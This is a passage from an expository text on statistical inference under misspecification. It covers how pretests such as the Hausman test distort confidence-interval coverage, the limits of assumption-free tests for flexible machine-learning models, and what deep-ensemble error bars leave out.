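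Regression models that pass the same test can also give different intervals. Copas and Eguchi predict a man's body fat from 13 measurements, such as age, height and waist size, using data on 251 men. There are 8,191 ways to choose which measurements to include, and 1,473 of them pass a test against the model with all 13. Two of the passing models use chest, abdomen and wrist circumference plus either age or height. For the first man in the data, the model with age gives an interval of 13.7% to 15.8%, and the model with height gives 16.0% to 17.5%.

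Copas and Eguchi prove that, for large samples, if the analyst may use any simpler model that passes a goodness-of-fit test, the intervals from those models together span at least √2 times the width of the general model's interval. For any value of the target, at least one passing model gives an interval that excludes it, so a researcher who wants to reject that value can always find a well-fitting model that does so. Accepting only the conclusions that every passing model supports is so strict that a nominal 5% test becomes a test at about 0.5% or less. Copas and Eguchi think using the general model would be better.

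### Errors that leave no trace

Some errors can't be found with any test or any amount of data. Suppose that in one town each weekly hour of tutoring raises exam scores by two points, and that nothing else connects tutoring with scores. In another town tutoring has no effect, but richer parents buy more of it, and their children would have scored higher anyway. Pupils there who get an extra hour score two points more on average, but only because their parents are richer. If all the variables are normally distributed, hours and scores can have exactly the same joint distribution in both towns.

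A straight line fits the data from both towns perfectly. In each town, a regression gives an interval that contains an effect of two points in 95% of samples, although the effect of tutoring in the second town is zero. Every test that uses only tutoring hours and scores passes equally often in both towns. To tell the towns apart, a researcher needs other data, such as a record of family wealth, or an experiment that assigns tutoring at random.

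In their survey of estimators under misspecification, Andrews and colleagues recommend that researchers separate evidence that a model fits the data from evidence that it links the data correctly to the target. Some assumptions about things nobody observes have testable consequences. Kaido's *Discussion* lists tests of whether an instrument is valid and whether a treatment works only through a particular channel. But a model can still be wrong when those consequences hold.

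### Reporting an interval only after a pass

Testing can also change the meaning of the interval that follows it. Suppose researchers record tutoring and exam scores for the same pupils over several years. They can compare pupils with one another as well as over time, which gives a precise estimate that is biased if tutored pupils are richer. Or they can compare each pupil only with the same pupil in other years, which removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as stable family wealth. Economists call these the random effects and fixed effects estimates. In 1978 the econometrician Jerry Hausman proposed a test of whether two such estimates differ by more than chance would explain. Many researchers report the random effects estimate if the test finds no such difference and the fixed effects estimate if it does.

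Suppose both estimates are normally distributed, with standard errors of 0.5 points per hour for the precise estimate and 1 point per hour for the within-pupil estimate, and the test has a 5% false-alarm rate. The table shows how this procedure performs for different amounts of bias in the precise estimate.

| Bias of precise estimate | Test passes | Coverage of precise interval when test passes | Coverage of the whole procedure |
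|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| 0.5 points | 91% | 83% | 82% |
| 1 point | 79% | 48% | 57% |
| 1.5 points | 59% | 15% | 47% |
| 2 points | 36% | 2% | 62% |

The test misses a bias of 0.5 points, which is one standard error, 91% of the time. In those cases, the precise interval covers the true effect 83% of the time, the same as if the researchers hadn't run the test. In large samples, chance errors in the precise estimate are independent of the gap between the two estimates, so a small gap gives no information about whether this particular interval contains the truth. A researcher who always used the within-pupil interval would have 95% coverage in every row, but the interval would be twice as wide.

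Kabaila, Mainzer and Farchione (2014), in *The impact of a Hausman pretest, applied to panel data*, calculated the coverage of this procedure for 100 individuals observed three times. At the amount of bias that lowered coverage most, a nominal 95% interval had about 75% coverage. Coverage improved greatly when they used a test with a 50% false-alarm rate, because the researcher then uses the safer estimate much more often.

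The worst case is much worse. Guggenberger (2009), in *The Impact of a Hausman Pretest on the Asymptotic Size*, studied the corresponding choice between ordinary least squares and an instrumental-variables estimate. The size of a test is the highest probability, over every situation the model allows, that it rejects a true hypothesis. Guggenberger found that the nominal test that follows the Hausman test has a size of 1 in large samples. *The impact of a Hausman pretest on the size* reaches the same result for repeated observations.

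Suppose, for example, that the safe estimate's standard error is ten times the precise estimate's, and that the precise estimate's bias is five times its own standard error. The gap between the estimates is then so noisy that the test detects the bias only 8% of the time. When the test misses the bias, the precise interval almost never contains the truth, so the whole procedure covers the truth at most about 8% of the time. Guggenberger recommends skipping the first test and always using the instrumental-variables estimate, or a more robust method if the instruments are weak.

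Researchers who let a criterion choose the variables in a regression face the same problem. Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, reject the idea that a consistent criterion, one that almost certainly picks the right model given enough data, has no effect on later inference in large samples. Suppose a researcher has data on 10,000 pupils, in which tutoring and family income have a correlation of 0.9. The Bayesian information criterion, a popular consistent criterion, keeps income only if its estimated coefficient is more than about 3 standard errors from zero. If the true coefficient is 2 standard errors from zero, the criterion drops income 85% of the time. When it does, the estimate for tutoring is biased by about four of its own standard errors, and the nominal 95% interval covers the true effect less than 2% of the time. Across all samples, coverage is at most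 about 16%.

With a larger sample, the criterion would keep an income effect of that size. But it would usually drop some smaller effect, and doing so would reduce coverage just as much, because the threshold for keeping an effect rises slowly with the sample size. Consistency is a guarantee for any one fixed truth as the sample grows, whereas a valid interval needs a guarantee that holds for every possible truth at the researcher's sample size. The coverage loss is much smaller if the researcher wants only the coefficient in whichever model the criterion chose, but the meaning of that coefficient changes from sample to sample.

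Passing a test can also provide some evidence that the model is right, but not enough. A difference-in-differences study compares how much an outcome changed in a group that received a treatment with how much it changed in a group that didn't. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the treatment. Researchers often test whether the trends were parallel in earlier periods. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) simulated data with no treatment effect and trends that drifted apart by a tenth of a standard deviation each period. Researchers who ignored the drift would have found a false effect in 72% of samples. Among samples that passed the pretest, the rate was 25%, still five times the nominal 5%.

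### The case for testing

The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos have long argued that researchers should probe their models' assumptions with severe tests. They hold that passing a test is evidence for a claim only if the claim would probably have failed the test if it were false. Hoover (2012), in *Hypothesis Testing in Econometric Models*, explains how to apply this standard. The researcher picks an alternative that is just big enough to matter and asks how probable the opposite result would have been under that alternative.

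Testing works for the electricity company's calls. If the Poisson model were right, the ratio of the counts' variance to their mean over 100 days would usually be between about 0.7 and 1.3. Because the calls come in bunches, the ratio is near 4, and a test of it detects the error almost every time. A ratio close to 1 would have given the company good evidence against bunching on that scale.

The Hausman test for tutoring is severe for a bias of 3 points, which it would detect 93% of the time, but not for a bias of 0.5 points, which it would detect only 9% of the time. Passing the test is therefore strong evidence against a large bias but almost no evidence against a smaller one that would still make the interval unreliable. No check of hours against scores can detect bias from unrecorded wealth, so no such check is a severe test for it.

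The statistician George Box, who wrote that "all models are wrong but some are useful", was critical of tests of whether a model is exactly right. In 1953 he objected to the habit of testing whether groups have equal variances before comparing their means. He compared this to sending out a rowing boat to find out whether the sea was calm enough for an ocean liner, because the preliminary test was more sensitive to non-normal data than the comparison it was meant to protect.

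Box's question is whether the model is close enough for its purpose, but whether a model passes a test depends on the sample size as much as on how wrong the model is. The straight line for braking distances between 90 and 110 kilometres per hour is close enough for most purposes, but with 10,000 braking tests a check for curvature would almost always reject it. With 20 braking tests, the same check would usually accept a line that was several metres off at lower speeds.

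Economists seem to have adopted something like Box's view. Andrews and colleagues examined 36 papers in the *American Economic Review* from 2020 to 2024 that used a common method of fitting models. Twenty-two had more conditions than parameters and so could have reported an over-identification test, but only three reported the test or its J-statistic. By contrast, 25 of the 36 papers informally compared the model's predictions with the data. Kaido suggests that researchers rarely report the test partly because failing it gives little guidance on how to repair the model, passing it doesn't show that the model is correct, and they worry about how testing affects later inference.

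Andrews and colleagues argue that researchers should report J even if they don't use it as a test, because it measures how much the answer depends on their choices. In the example where each instrument has a standard error of 2 points, the equally weighted average is 9%, with a standard error of 1.2 points. A researcher who accepts a standard error of 1.3 points can choose weights that give any answer from 7.5% to 10.5%. The width of this range is proportional to the square root of J, so if the three instruments had agreed exactly, changing the weights would not have changed the answer.

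### What repeated passes show

Suppose ten independent studies each run the over-identification test, and in each study one instrument has the error that the test detects 23% of the time. The chance that all ten pass is about 8%, compared with 60% if the model were right. Ten passes are therefore substantial evidence against an error of that size in a single instrument.

Ten passes are much weaker evidence that the combined result is reliable. The average of the ten estimates has a standard error about a third as large as a single estimate's, so an error about a third as large is enough to lower its coverage by 12 percentage points. With an error that small, all ten studies would pass 51% of the time, not much less than the 60% for a perfect model. One test on the pooled data would do better, detecting the error 23% of the time. If all the instruments share an error, any number of passes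 is exactly as likely as it would be without the error.

An equivalence test of parallel trends passes only if the data show that any departure from them is negligible, whereas an ordinary test passes unless the data show a departure. Mikhaeil and Harshaw (2025) describe recent equivalence tests in *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences*. Usually, a 90% interval for the departure must lie inside a tolerance fixed beforehand. In the tutoring example, a researcher who would tolerate a bias of 0.5 points could never pass, because the interval for the gap between the two estimates would extend 1.4 points either way even if they agreed exactly. The study has too little data to show that the bias is within that tolerance, though it would pass the ordinary test 91% of the time if the bias were 0.5 points.

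An equivalence test can put an upper limit on the bias here only if we assume that the within-pupil estimate is itself unbiased. If wealth changes over the years and families adjust their tutoring, both estimates can be wrong. Other upper limits on the bias also require an extra assumption.

Armstrong describes several such assumptions. The simplest is that the errors are no larger than the smallest amount the data fail to reject. With unlimited data, this would make the true effect in the schooling estimates exactly 9%, the pseudo-true value. Another common assumption is that unrecorded causes matter no more than recorded ones. If the coefficient on tutoring falls from 3 points to 2 when the researcher adds parents' education and earlier grades, the recorded variables account for 1 point of bias. If the unrecorded ones add at most another point of bias in either direction, the effect is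 between 1 and 3 points. Armstrong warns that the formal conditions for this reasoning can be tricky to state.

Mikhaeil and Harshaw propose an assumption that makes the pretest necessary. The assumption is that if the trends before treatment differed by less than an acceptable amount, the difference afterwards is no larger than it was before. If the trends differed by more, the later difference could be anything, so the researcher has to run the test before she can use the data. If the data pass, she reports an interval that allows for the estimated earlier difference and the uncertainty in that estimate. Under the assumption, these intervals keep their coverage in large samples among studies that pass, unless the earlier difference is very close to the acceptable limit.

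Mikhaeil and Harshaw apply this to a reform in Vietnam that abolished elected district councils in some provinces. Before the reform, trends in educational and cultural programmes were almost parallel in the two groups of provinces, and trends in the use of tap water differed slightly. Both outcomes pass the test, and both intervals are wider than the conventional ones and contain zero. For agricultural support centres, the earlier trends differed so much that the outcome fails the test, and they report no interval. The data can show whether the trends were similar before the reform, but the claim that they would have stayed similar without it has to rest on knowledge of how officials chose the provinces and what else was happening in them.

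## Why the check is harder for flexible machine-learning models

Braking distance curves upward with speed, so a straight line fitted to it leaves a pattern in the residuals that a test can detect. A large neural network can fit almost any pattern in its training data, including noise, and may leave no residuals to test. People who use such models therefore judge them on held-out data, which were not used in training. Held-out data can be used to measure how well the model predicts, but not to determine whether the model class contains a better model or the true relationship.

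### What held-out data measure

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patient records and wants to predict which patients will return within a month. It trains a network on 500 records and tests it on the other 500. The network gives each patient a probability of returning, and the loss is the squared difference between that probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient returns and 0 if not. The average loss on the test records is 0.09.

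The loss can't exceed 1, so the hospital can use Hoeffding's inequality, as the baker did for loaves of limited weight. With 95% confidence, the network's average loss over all patients is at most

0.09 + √(log(20)/(2 × 500)) ≈ 0.145.

This holds for any network and any population, as long as the records are a random sample. The class risk is the lowest average loss that functions in the class can reach or approach. The trained network is in the class, so 0.145 is also an upper limit on the class risk.

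The 0.09 has two possible sources. If π(x) is the true probability of return for patients with record x, and f̂(x) is the network's prediction, then

average loss = E[π(X)(1 − π(X))] + E[(f̂(X) − π(X))²].

The first term is noise, which no model can remove, and the second is misfit. Suppose the network predicts 10% for everyone. If every patient really has a 10% chance of returning, the noise is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and the misfit is zero. But if each patient's record determines whether they return, and a tenth of patients do, the noise is zero and the misfit is 0.09.

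### When noise and misfit look the same

The two cases can produce identical data. Suppose that in a second hospital, someone rolled a ten-sided die once for every possible record, and patients return only if the roll for their record was a 1. The record then determines the outcome, but patients with nearly identical blood tests can have opposite outcomes. If no record occurs twice, data from this hospital have the same distribution as data from one where each patient has a 10% chance of returning.

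Repeated records would distinguish the two hospitals. Among 200 pairs of patients with identical records, the outcomes would differ in about 36 pairs at the first hospital and in none at the second. But a record with dozens of precise measurements almost never repeats.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied confidence intervals for the probability π(x) that have 95% coverage, on average over patients, for every distribution the data could come from. Barber proved that if records never repeat, any such interval must also contain the outcome itself, 0 or 1, at least 95% of the time. If every patient has a 50% chance of returning, the interval must therefore be at least 0.95 wide on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The minimum is 0.75 if every patient has a 10% chance, and 0.5 if every patient has a 5% chance. These limits don't depend on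 the sample size, so the intervals must be this wide even with a million records and the same probability for every patient.

*Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (Medarametla and Candès, 2021) shows the same limit for numerical outcomes, such as a patient's recovery time in days. The paper covers the median because, as Bahadur and Savage showed, no useful assumption-free interval exists for a mean. An interval that contains the median recovery time of patients with a given record in 95% of cases, whatever the distribution, must also contain the next patient's own recovery time in at least 95% of cases. It is therefore a prediction interval, and it can't shrink to zero as data accumulate unless there is no noise.

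Their proof starts with a long list of patients, no two with the same record. If the list were the whole population, each patient would be the only one with her record, so the median recovery time for that record would be her own. An interval that is valid for every population is valid for this one, so it must cover the patients' own times. A sample that is small compared with the list almost never contains the same patient twice, so it looks like a sample from the real population.

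Useful intervals for the median exist, but they are wide. An interval that misses the median also misses at least half of the outcomes, so any 97.5% prediction interval is a valid 95% interval for the median. Medarametla and Candès tested several such intervals on a distribution they designed to make the median nearly impossible to locate. Outcomes ran from −1 to 1, and nominal 90% intervals from 5,000 observations were about 2 wide on average, the whole range. A standard machine-learning method without this guarantee gave slightly narrower intervals, which covered the median 84% of the time.

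### Certifying that no model in a class is perfect

Before asking whether a class contains the truth, we can ask whether it contains a perfect model, one with zero loss. In *Are all models wrong?*, Manuel Müller, Yuetian Luo and Barber looked for a lower limit on the class risk that is correct in at least 95% of samples from any distribution. A limit above zero would show, with 95% confidence, that no model in the class is perfect.

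An upper limit on the class risk needs only one good function, such as the hospital's network, but a lower limit has to hold for every function in the class at once, including those nobody has tried. The natural starting point for a lower limit is the smallest average loss that any function in the class achieves on the sample. On average this is below the class risk, because the function that achieves it is chosen to fit that particular sample.

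This works for simple classes of model. Suppose the hospital tries a logistic model with ten inputs, and no choice of weights brings the average loss on all 1,000 records below 0.08. If the loss is bounded, a method from Müller and colleagues can turn this into a guarantee that, with 95% confidence, no such model has an average loss below 0.06 in the population. The calculation requires the lowest average loss that any model in the class can reach on the records. An optimiser that stops early would overstate that minimum and make the limit too high.

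If a class can interpolate the sample, meaning that some function in it fits every point with zero error, the smallest average loss is zero and so is this limit. Müller and colleagues measure a class's flexibility by its interpolation capacity N, the largest sample that it can always fit perfectly. N is d for linear functions of d inputs and may be in the millions for a network with millions of weights.

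They distinguish three regimes. If N is smaller than the sample size n, a positive lower limit is always available. If N is much larger than n², no valid method can do meaningfully better than chance. Between n and roughly n², the answer depends on the class. The result for very flexible classes follows from a bound on any valid method:

P(the method certifies that no model in the class is perfect) ≤ α + n²/(2N).

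If the hospital's class of networks can interpolate 10 million records, a method with a 5% error rate that uses the hospital's 1,000 records can certify this at most 5% + 1,000²/(2 × 10,000,000) = 10% of the time. A method that ignored the records and issued the certificate at random 5% of the time would also be valid. If the class could interpolate a billion records, the bound would be 5.05%. The bound applies however noisy the outcomes are, even if they are coin tosses.

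The proof again uses a list. We draw 10 million patients from the real population and treat them as the entire population. Since N is 10 million, some network in the class fits all of them perfectly, so a perfect model exists for this population. A valid method can therefore wrongly certify that none exists in at most 5% of samples from it.

In that world, a random sample of 1,000 patients can include the same patient more than once. A sample has about 500,000 pairs, and each pair has a one-in-10-million chance of being the same patient, so the probability of any repetition is at most 5%. Without a repetition, the sample is 1,000 different patients from the list, who are themselves a random sample from the real population, so nothing in the data distinguishes the two worlds. The method can therefore issue the certificate in the real world at most 5 percentage points more often than in the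 list, which is at most 10% of the time.

### Two classes between the extremes

With 1,000 records and a capacity of 100,000, the bound exceeds 100%, so it rules nothing out. Müller and colleagues show that two classes with such capacities behave in opposite ways.

Even for linear functions, a valid method can rarely certify that none is perfect when there are many more inputs than patients. If the inputs are normally distributed, the chance of certifying this is at most 5% plus ½√(n/(d − n − 1)), where n is the number of patients and d is the number of inputs. With 1,000 patients, the limit is 22% for 10,000 inputs and 10% for 101,001 inputs. The limit is low because data from an exact linear rule with suitably random weights look almost the same as data with pure noise.

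The other class consists of functions that take at most m different values, such as a decision tree with m leaves. For any m points with different inputs, some function in the class fits them all exactly, so a class with m = 100,000 can fit a sample of 1,000. Yet a valid method can certify that none of these functions is perfect. If one were, the outcomes could take only 100,000 different values, and at least two outcomes would be equal in more than 99% of samples of 1,000, for the same reason that two people in a crowd usually share a birthday. If the hospital measures recovery times to many decimal places and finds no two alike, it can conclude that no such tree is perfect.

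That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because a function with a limited number of values can't exactly match an outcome that varies continuously, even if the difference is too small to matter. When m is much larger than n, the loss that Müller and colleagues' method can certify shrinks roughly in proportion to n/m.

### What "wrong" means in the theorem

George Box's remark that all models are wrong was about model classes that don't describe the data exactly. Müller and colleagues call a function wrong if its loss is above zero, which noise alone can cause. If every patient has a 10% chance of returning, even the true function has a loss of 0.09, so a certificate that every model in the class has a loss above zero would not be evidence of misspecification.

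A misspecification test still faces the same bound. In the list of 10 million patients, the network that fits everyone perfectly is the true function, so the class is correctly specified. A test that rejects correct classes at most 5% of the time, whatever the distribution, can therefore reject this class in at most 5% of samples from the list. By the same argument, it can reject the class in the real world at most 10% of the time, even if the class is badly wrong there. The argument no longer holds if the analyst assumes that real outcomes contain a certain amount of noise, or that the true function is smooth, because those assumptions rule out the list.

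The theorem also matters when the hospital decides whether to collect more records or try a different kind of model. The hospital's network has a loss of 0.09. More records will hardly help if the best network in the class has a loss of 0.085, but they might help a great deal if the best has a loss of 0.02. The difference between a trained model's risk and the class risk is one form of excess risk, and an upper limit on it requires a lower limit on the class risk. For a very flexible class, the only lower limit the hospital can defend without assumptions is usually zero.

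The hospital might instead ask how well its training procedure does on average with a given number of records. *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) shows that this is much harder than evaluating one trained network. Evaluating a trained network takes only held-out records, but evaluating the procedure takes many separate training sets, because its performance also depends on which records it trains on. If the hospital has 1,000 records and wants to know how the procedure performs when trained on 900, it has the equivalent of about one independent trial. Cross-validation, which trains repeatedly on overlapping parts of the data, doesn't remove this limit. The paper proves the limit for any test that can run the procedure but not analyse its code. It holds even if the procedure is stable, meaning that small changes in the training data barely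 affect its predictions, unless it is so stable that every training set gives essentially the same model.

### Confidence intervals built on machine-learning predictions

Researchers increasingly use machine learning to help build a confidence interval for another quantity, usually a causal effect. Suppose a researcher studying tutoring has recorded every variable that matters, including family wealth. She trains one model to predict exam scores from those variables and another to predict tutoring hours. On data that neither model was trained on, she subtracts each model's predictions from the actual values and measures how the leftover scores vary with the leftover hours. Statisticians call this doubly robust machine learning, because the bias is small if either model is accurate.

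The leftovers' estimated covariance has a bias of

E[(b̂(X) − b(X))(p̂(X) − p(X))],

where b(x) and p(x) are the true average scores and hours for pupils with characteristics x, and b̂ and p̂ are the two models' predictions. Suppose the noise in scores and in hours each has a standard deviation of 1. With 10,000 pupils, the standard error of the covariance is about 0.01. If each model is typically off by 0.1, the bias can also reach 0.01, which would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to 83%. The held-out mean squared error of each model would then be 1.01. To know whether the interval is safe, the researcher would have to know whether that 1.01 is 1.00 of noise and 0.01 of misfit or all noise.

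*On nearly assumption-free tests of nominal confidence interval coverage for causal parameters* (Liu, Mukherjee and Robins, 2019) develops a test that can detect some of these failures without assuming anything about how smooth the true functions are. The simplest case is an interval for the noise, such as the average variance of tutoring hours among pupils with the same characteristics. The held-out mean squared error overestimates this noise by exactly the misfit, E[(p̂(X) − p(X))²].

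The test uses many patterns, which are functions of the recorded variables, and estimates how much of the misfit they explain. The misfit is an average of squares, so adding patterns can only increase the share explained. The explained part is therefore an estimated minimum for the whole bias. If this minimum is large compared with the standard error, the interval is unreliable.

Liu and colleagues simulated data with only two recorded variables, using 5,000 observations to train the model and 5,000 more to compute the interval. The true noise was 1, and the estimates were too high by 0.229 on average, about 14 standard errors. None of the 100 nominal 90% intervals contained the true value, even though the model's error was close to the smallest that any method could guarantee for functions as rough as the simulated one. In 99% of samples, the test with 64 patterns rejected the claim that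 the bias was below three quarters of a standard error. With 4,096 patterns, subtracting the detected bias reduced the bias to 0.048 and raised coverage to 46%.

The test can show that an interval is bad but can't show that one is good, because the misfit may lie in finer patterns than any the researcher tries. Liu and colleagues conclude that without assumptions no method can give an upper limit on the bias or a lower limit on the coverage. They defend their test with what they call the "skeptic's social norm", which allows someone to criticise an interval without offering a better one.

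For the covariance of scores and hours, even detecting a bad interval is harder. The bias is an average of products, which can be positive for some pupils and negative for others, so the part the patterns miss might cancel the part they find. Liu and colleagues can conclude that the interval is bad only if they assume that such cancellation practically never happens. Without that assumption, they test the researcher's argument for the interval, which is usually that the product of the two models' typical errors is small compared with the standard error. *Assumption-lean falsification tests of rate double-robustness of double-machine-learning estimators* (2023) develops tests of this argument. Rejecting the argument doesn't prove that the interval is wrong, because the errors might still cancel, but the researcher loses her reason for trusting the interval. No such test is certain to detect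 a false argument, even with unlimited data.

### Comparing one class with another

A researcher may not need to know whether a class contains a perfect model, or even the true one, if she can find out whether a rival class contains a better one. Cecil and Mentch (2025), in *Model Class Selection*, test whether the best model in a class is as good as the best in any competing class. Their tests are designed for questions such as whether a simple, interpretable model could match a neural network.

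Their basic procedure splits the data, fits a model from each class on one part, and compares the models' losses on the other. Suppose the hospital later has thousands of records, and its network's held-out loss is 0.010 lower than the ten-input logistic model's, with a standard error of 0.003. Both models are tested on the same patients, so noise in the outcomes adds equally to their expected losses and cancels in the difference. If the fitted logistic model is close to the best of its kind, no logistic model with those inputs predicts as well as the network.

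If the network has a lower average squared loss than the best logistic model, that is also evidence that the logistic model is misspecified, even if the network is wrong too. The true probabilities have the lowest average squared loss of any function, so if the logistic class contained them, no network could do better than its best model.

The comparison is much less informative when the logistic model does better, because the class of networks may still contain a better network that the training procedure missed. To draw a conclusion about the whole class, Cecil and Mentch require the fitted model's risk to approach the lowest in the class as data accumulate. This usually happens only if the loss on the sample approaches the loss in the population for all functions in the class at once. Classes of limited flexibility meet this condition, but a class that can interpolate any data set doesn't.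 Cecil and Mentch also describe a version that tests every model in the class and rejects the class only if it rejects all of them. This version can give a finite-sample guarantee without a near-optimal fit, but it may take too much computation.

The guarantee is relative to the models compared. Even if the logistic model and the network perform equally well, both may be far from the truth, and a third class of models might beat them.

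### What assumptions buy

If the true function π(x) is smooth, it changes little between patients with similar records. These patients are then approximate repeats, and their outcomes show how much of the variation is noise. This works well with one input, because a large sample has close neighbours everywhere, but with many inputs even the nearest neighbours are far apart.

Barber gives the standard rate for functions whose steepness has a limit. With n observations and d inputs, the error of the best estimate at a point shrinks in proportion to n to the power −1/(2 + d). Halving the error takes eight times as much data with one input, 4,096 times as much with ten, and about four million times as much with 20. Assuming smoothness therefore helps much less with a patient record, which has many inputs, than with a curve, unless the function depends on only a few of the inputs or has some other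 structure. The analyst also has to know the limit on steepness in advance, because Low showed that she can't safely choose it from the data.

Linear classes need less. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, show how to estimate how well the best linear function would predict, even with far too little data to find that function. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and both inputs and outcomes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. If a linear function explains part of the outcome, two patients with similar inputs tend to have similar outcomes. For patients i and j, the product

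yᵢ × yⱼ × (xᵢ · xⱼ)

has an average equal to the share of the outcome's variance that the best linear function explains. A sample of 1,000 has about 500,000 pairs to average over. With 10,000 inputs and an outcome that is pure noise, the standard error of the estimated share is about 0.14.

That is easily enough to tell a share of 0 from a share of 1, whereas without assumptions a valid method could rule out a perfect linear function in this setting at most 22% of the time. The improvement relies on knowing how the inputs vary together and on limits to how often they take extreme values. An analyst who doesn't know how the inputs vary together can't rule out that the outcome depends on a combination that barely varies, which would make the signal almost undetectable in the products. Kong and Valiant prove that with no such restriction, no method can reliably distinguish a noise-free linear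 rule from pure noise, even with a sample proportional to the number of inputs. With the restriction, their method doesn't require the true relationship to be linear, but the variance it leaves unexplained still mixes noise with curvature.

Wainwright (2025), in *Wild refitting for black box prediction*, proposed a way to estimate the misfit of a network that nobody can analyse mathematically, by training the model again on artificial data. The analyst flips the sign of each residual at random, multiplies the residuals by a chosen factor and adds them to the model's predictions. She then trains on these new outcomes and sees how closely the new model follows the artificial noise. A model that follows it closely probably followed the real noise too. Under suitable conditions, the method gives an upper limit on the average squared distance between the fitted function and the truth at the observed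 inputs. If the network fits its data exactly, its residuals are all zero, so she has to compute them from another fit.

The method is consistent with the impossibility results because it makes assumptions of its own. The misfit equals the fitted model's average squared error on the sample, minus the true function's, plus twice a term that measures how far the model has followed the noise. Refitting estimates only the last term. If the class contains the true function, the fitted model's error on the sample is at most the true function's, so the last term alone gives an upper limit on the misfit. If the class doesn't contain it, the difference between the two errors can be positive, and the analyst can't calculate that difference without knowing the noise. *Perturbing the Derivative* (2025), which adapts the method to other kinds of loss, notes that with a misspecified class the fitted model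 converges to the best approximation in the class, which is the machine-learning counterpart of a pseudo-true value.

Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *Interleaved Resampling and Refitting*, extend the approach from the observed inputs to new ones and reduce the computation by retraining on much smaller samples. They assume that the noise is bounded, that no region of inputs is too rare or too common, and that the functions in the class have limited variation at very fine scales, which excludes rules like the second hospital's die rolls. They also assume that the class contains the true function. If it does, their method can estimate how far a trained network is from that function, but the hospital would need some other reason to believe that the class contains it.

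## What the error bars on neural networks leave out

Without assumptions, the hospital can't put a useful limit on how far its network is from the true probabilities. Researchers still put error bars on neural networks, and most of their methods fit many networks and measure how much the predictions differ. If all the networks make the same mistake, their predictions agree, so the error bar doesn't include the mistake.

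### Fitting many networks

Suppose the hospital trains a network to predict each patient's recovery time. The network gives an expected time in days and a variance, which describes how widely the times of similar patients scatter. In 2017, Balaji Lakshminarayanan, Alexander Pritzel and Charles Blundell introduced deep ensembles, which are sets of such networks with the same design and training data. The networks differ only in the random choices made in training, such as the starting weights and the order of the records.

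Suppose five networks predict 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 days for one patient, each with a variance of 4. The ensemble predicts the average, 10 days. The five predictions have a variance of 2 around that average, so the total variance is 4 + 2 = 6. Researchers call the 4 aleatoric uncertainty, meaning randomness that would remain however much data the hospital collected. They call the 2 epistemic uncertainty, meaning ignorance that more data or a better model could reduce.

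The bootstrap adds up the variances in the same way but trains each network on a different random resample of the records. Bayesian methods draw networks from a posterior distribution over the weights. Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a large network, so analysts approximate it. The Laplace approximation centers a normal distribution on one set of fitted weights. Monte Carlo dropout trains one network and switches off a random share of its units each time it predicts. In all these methods, the epistemic part of the error bar is the variance among the predictions of the networks trained or drawn.

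### The parts of the error

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, argue that this variance is always an incomplete measure of what the analyst doesn't know. Let f(x) be the true average recovery time of patients with record x. Imagine repeating the whole study many times, with new patients and new random starts, and let f̄(x) be the average of all the resulting predictions. If a network from one of these studies predicts a new patient's recovery time, its expected squared error is

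noise + (f(x) − f̄(x))² + data variance + training variance.

The noise is the variance in recovery time among patients with the same record. Data variance is the variation in predictions that comes from which patients were in the study, and training variance is the variation in predictions between random starts on the same data.

The gap between f(x) and f̄(x) is the bias, and it has two causes. Approximation error is the distance from the truth to the best function in the model class, such as the best straight line through a curve. Estimation bias is the distance from that best function to what training produces on average. (Jiménez and colleagues also count changes in the population between training and use, which this formula leaves out.)

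| Part of the error | Deep ensemble | Bootstrap | Approximate Bayesian methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Yes, mixed with bias | Yes, mixed with bias | Yes, mixed with bias |
| Approximation error | No | No | No |
| Estimation bias | No | No | No |
| Data variance | No | Partly | Partly |
| Training variance | Yes | Yes, if every network gets a new random start | Usually not |

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, measured how much a deep ensemble loses by leaving out data variance. For each of four classification tasks, they trained a separate ensemble on each of many resampled data sets. The data variance was 11% as large as the training variance for 50,000 small photographs, 30% for 1.28 million larger ones, 37% for news articles, and 66% for only 900 images of skin lesions. An ordinary deep ensemble recovered between 84% and 98% of the training variance.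 Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work well because they capture the larger part of the uncertainty.

That is a good reason to use the variance among the networks to rank cases from more to less certain, but it doesn't make that variance the right width for a confidence interval. The ensemble's prediction is an average, and averaging 25 networks removes 96% of the training variance but none of the data variance. If we treat the measured components as variances, the average of 25 networks in the skin-lesion task has a variance of about 0.66 + 1/25 = 0.70 times the training variance, and nearly all of that is data variance, which the ensemble doesn't measure. Error bars based on the training variance would therefore be somewhat too wide here. If the data variance were instead three times the training variance, a nominal 95% interval would cover the average prediction only about 74%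 of the time, even without any bias.

### Bias that looks like noise

The noise term causes a different problem. Networks that predict a variance usually learn it by minimising

(y − f̂(x))²/(2v) + log(v)/2,

where f̂(x) is the predicted mean and v the predicted variance. For a given f̂(x), the average of this expression is smallest when v equals the average of (y − f̂(x))², which is

(f(x) − f̂(x))² + noise.

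So whenever the predicted mean is wrong, the network adds its own squared error to the noise it reports.

Jiménez and colleagues demonstrate this with artificial data in which x runs from 0 to 1 and

y = sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) + noise,

where the noise has a standard deviation of x². Between 0 and 0.4, the curve goes through more than seven full waves and there is almost no noise. Above 0.4, the curve is gentle and the noise is large. Fewer than a fifth of the data points fall in the wavy part.

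Their deep ensemble smoothed over many of the waves, which can make its noise estimates much too large. Near x = 0.1, for example, the true standard deviation of the noise is 0.01. A network that predicts a flat line at 0 there, while the curve swings between −1 and 1, is typically off by 0.71. It would therefore estimate the standard deviation of the noise as 0.71, about 70 times the true value.

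The ensemble's networks all smoothed over the waves in much the same way, so their predictions differed little. The curve there is almost perfectly predictable, and either more data or a better model would help a great deal. But the output showed a lot of noise and little epistemic uncertainty, so a reader would conclude that neither could help.

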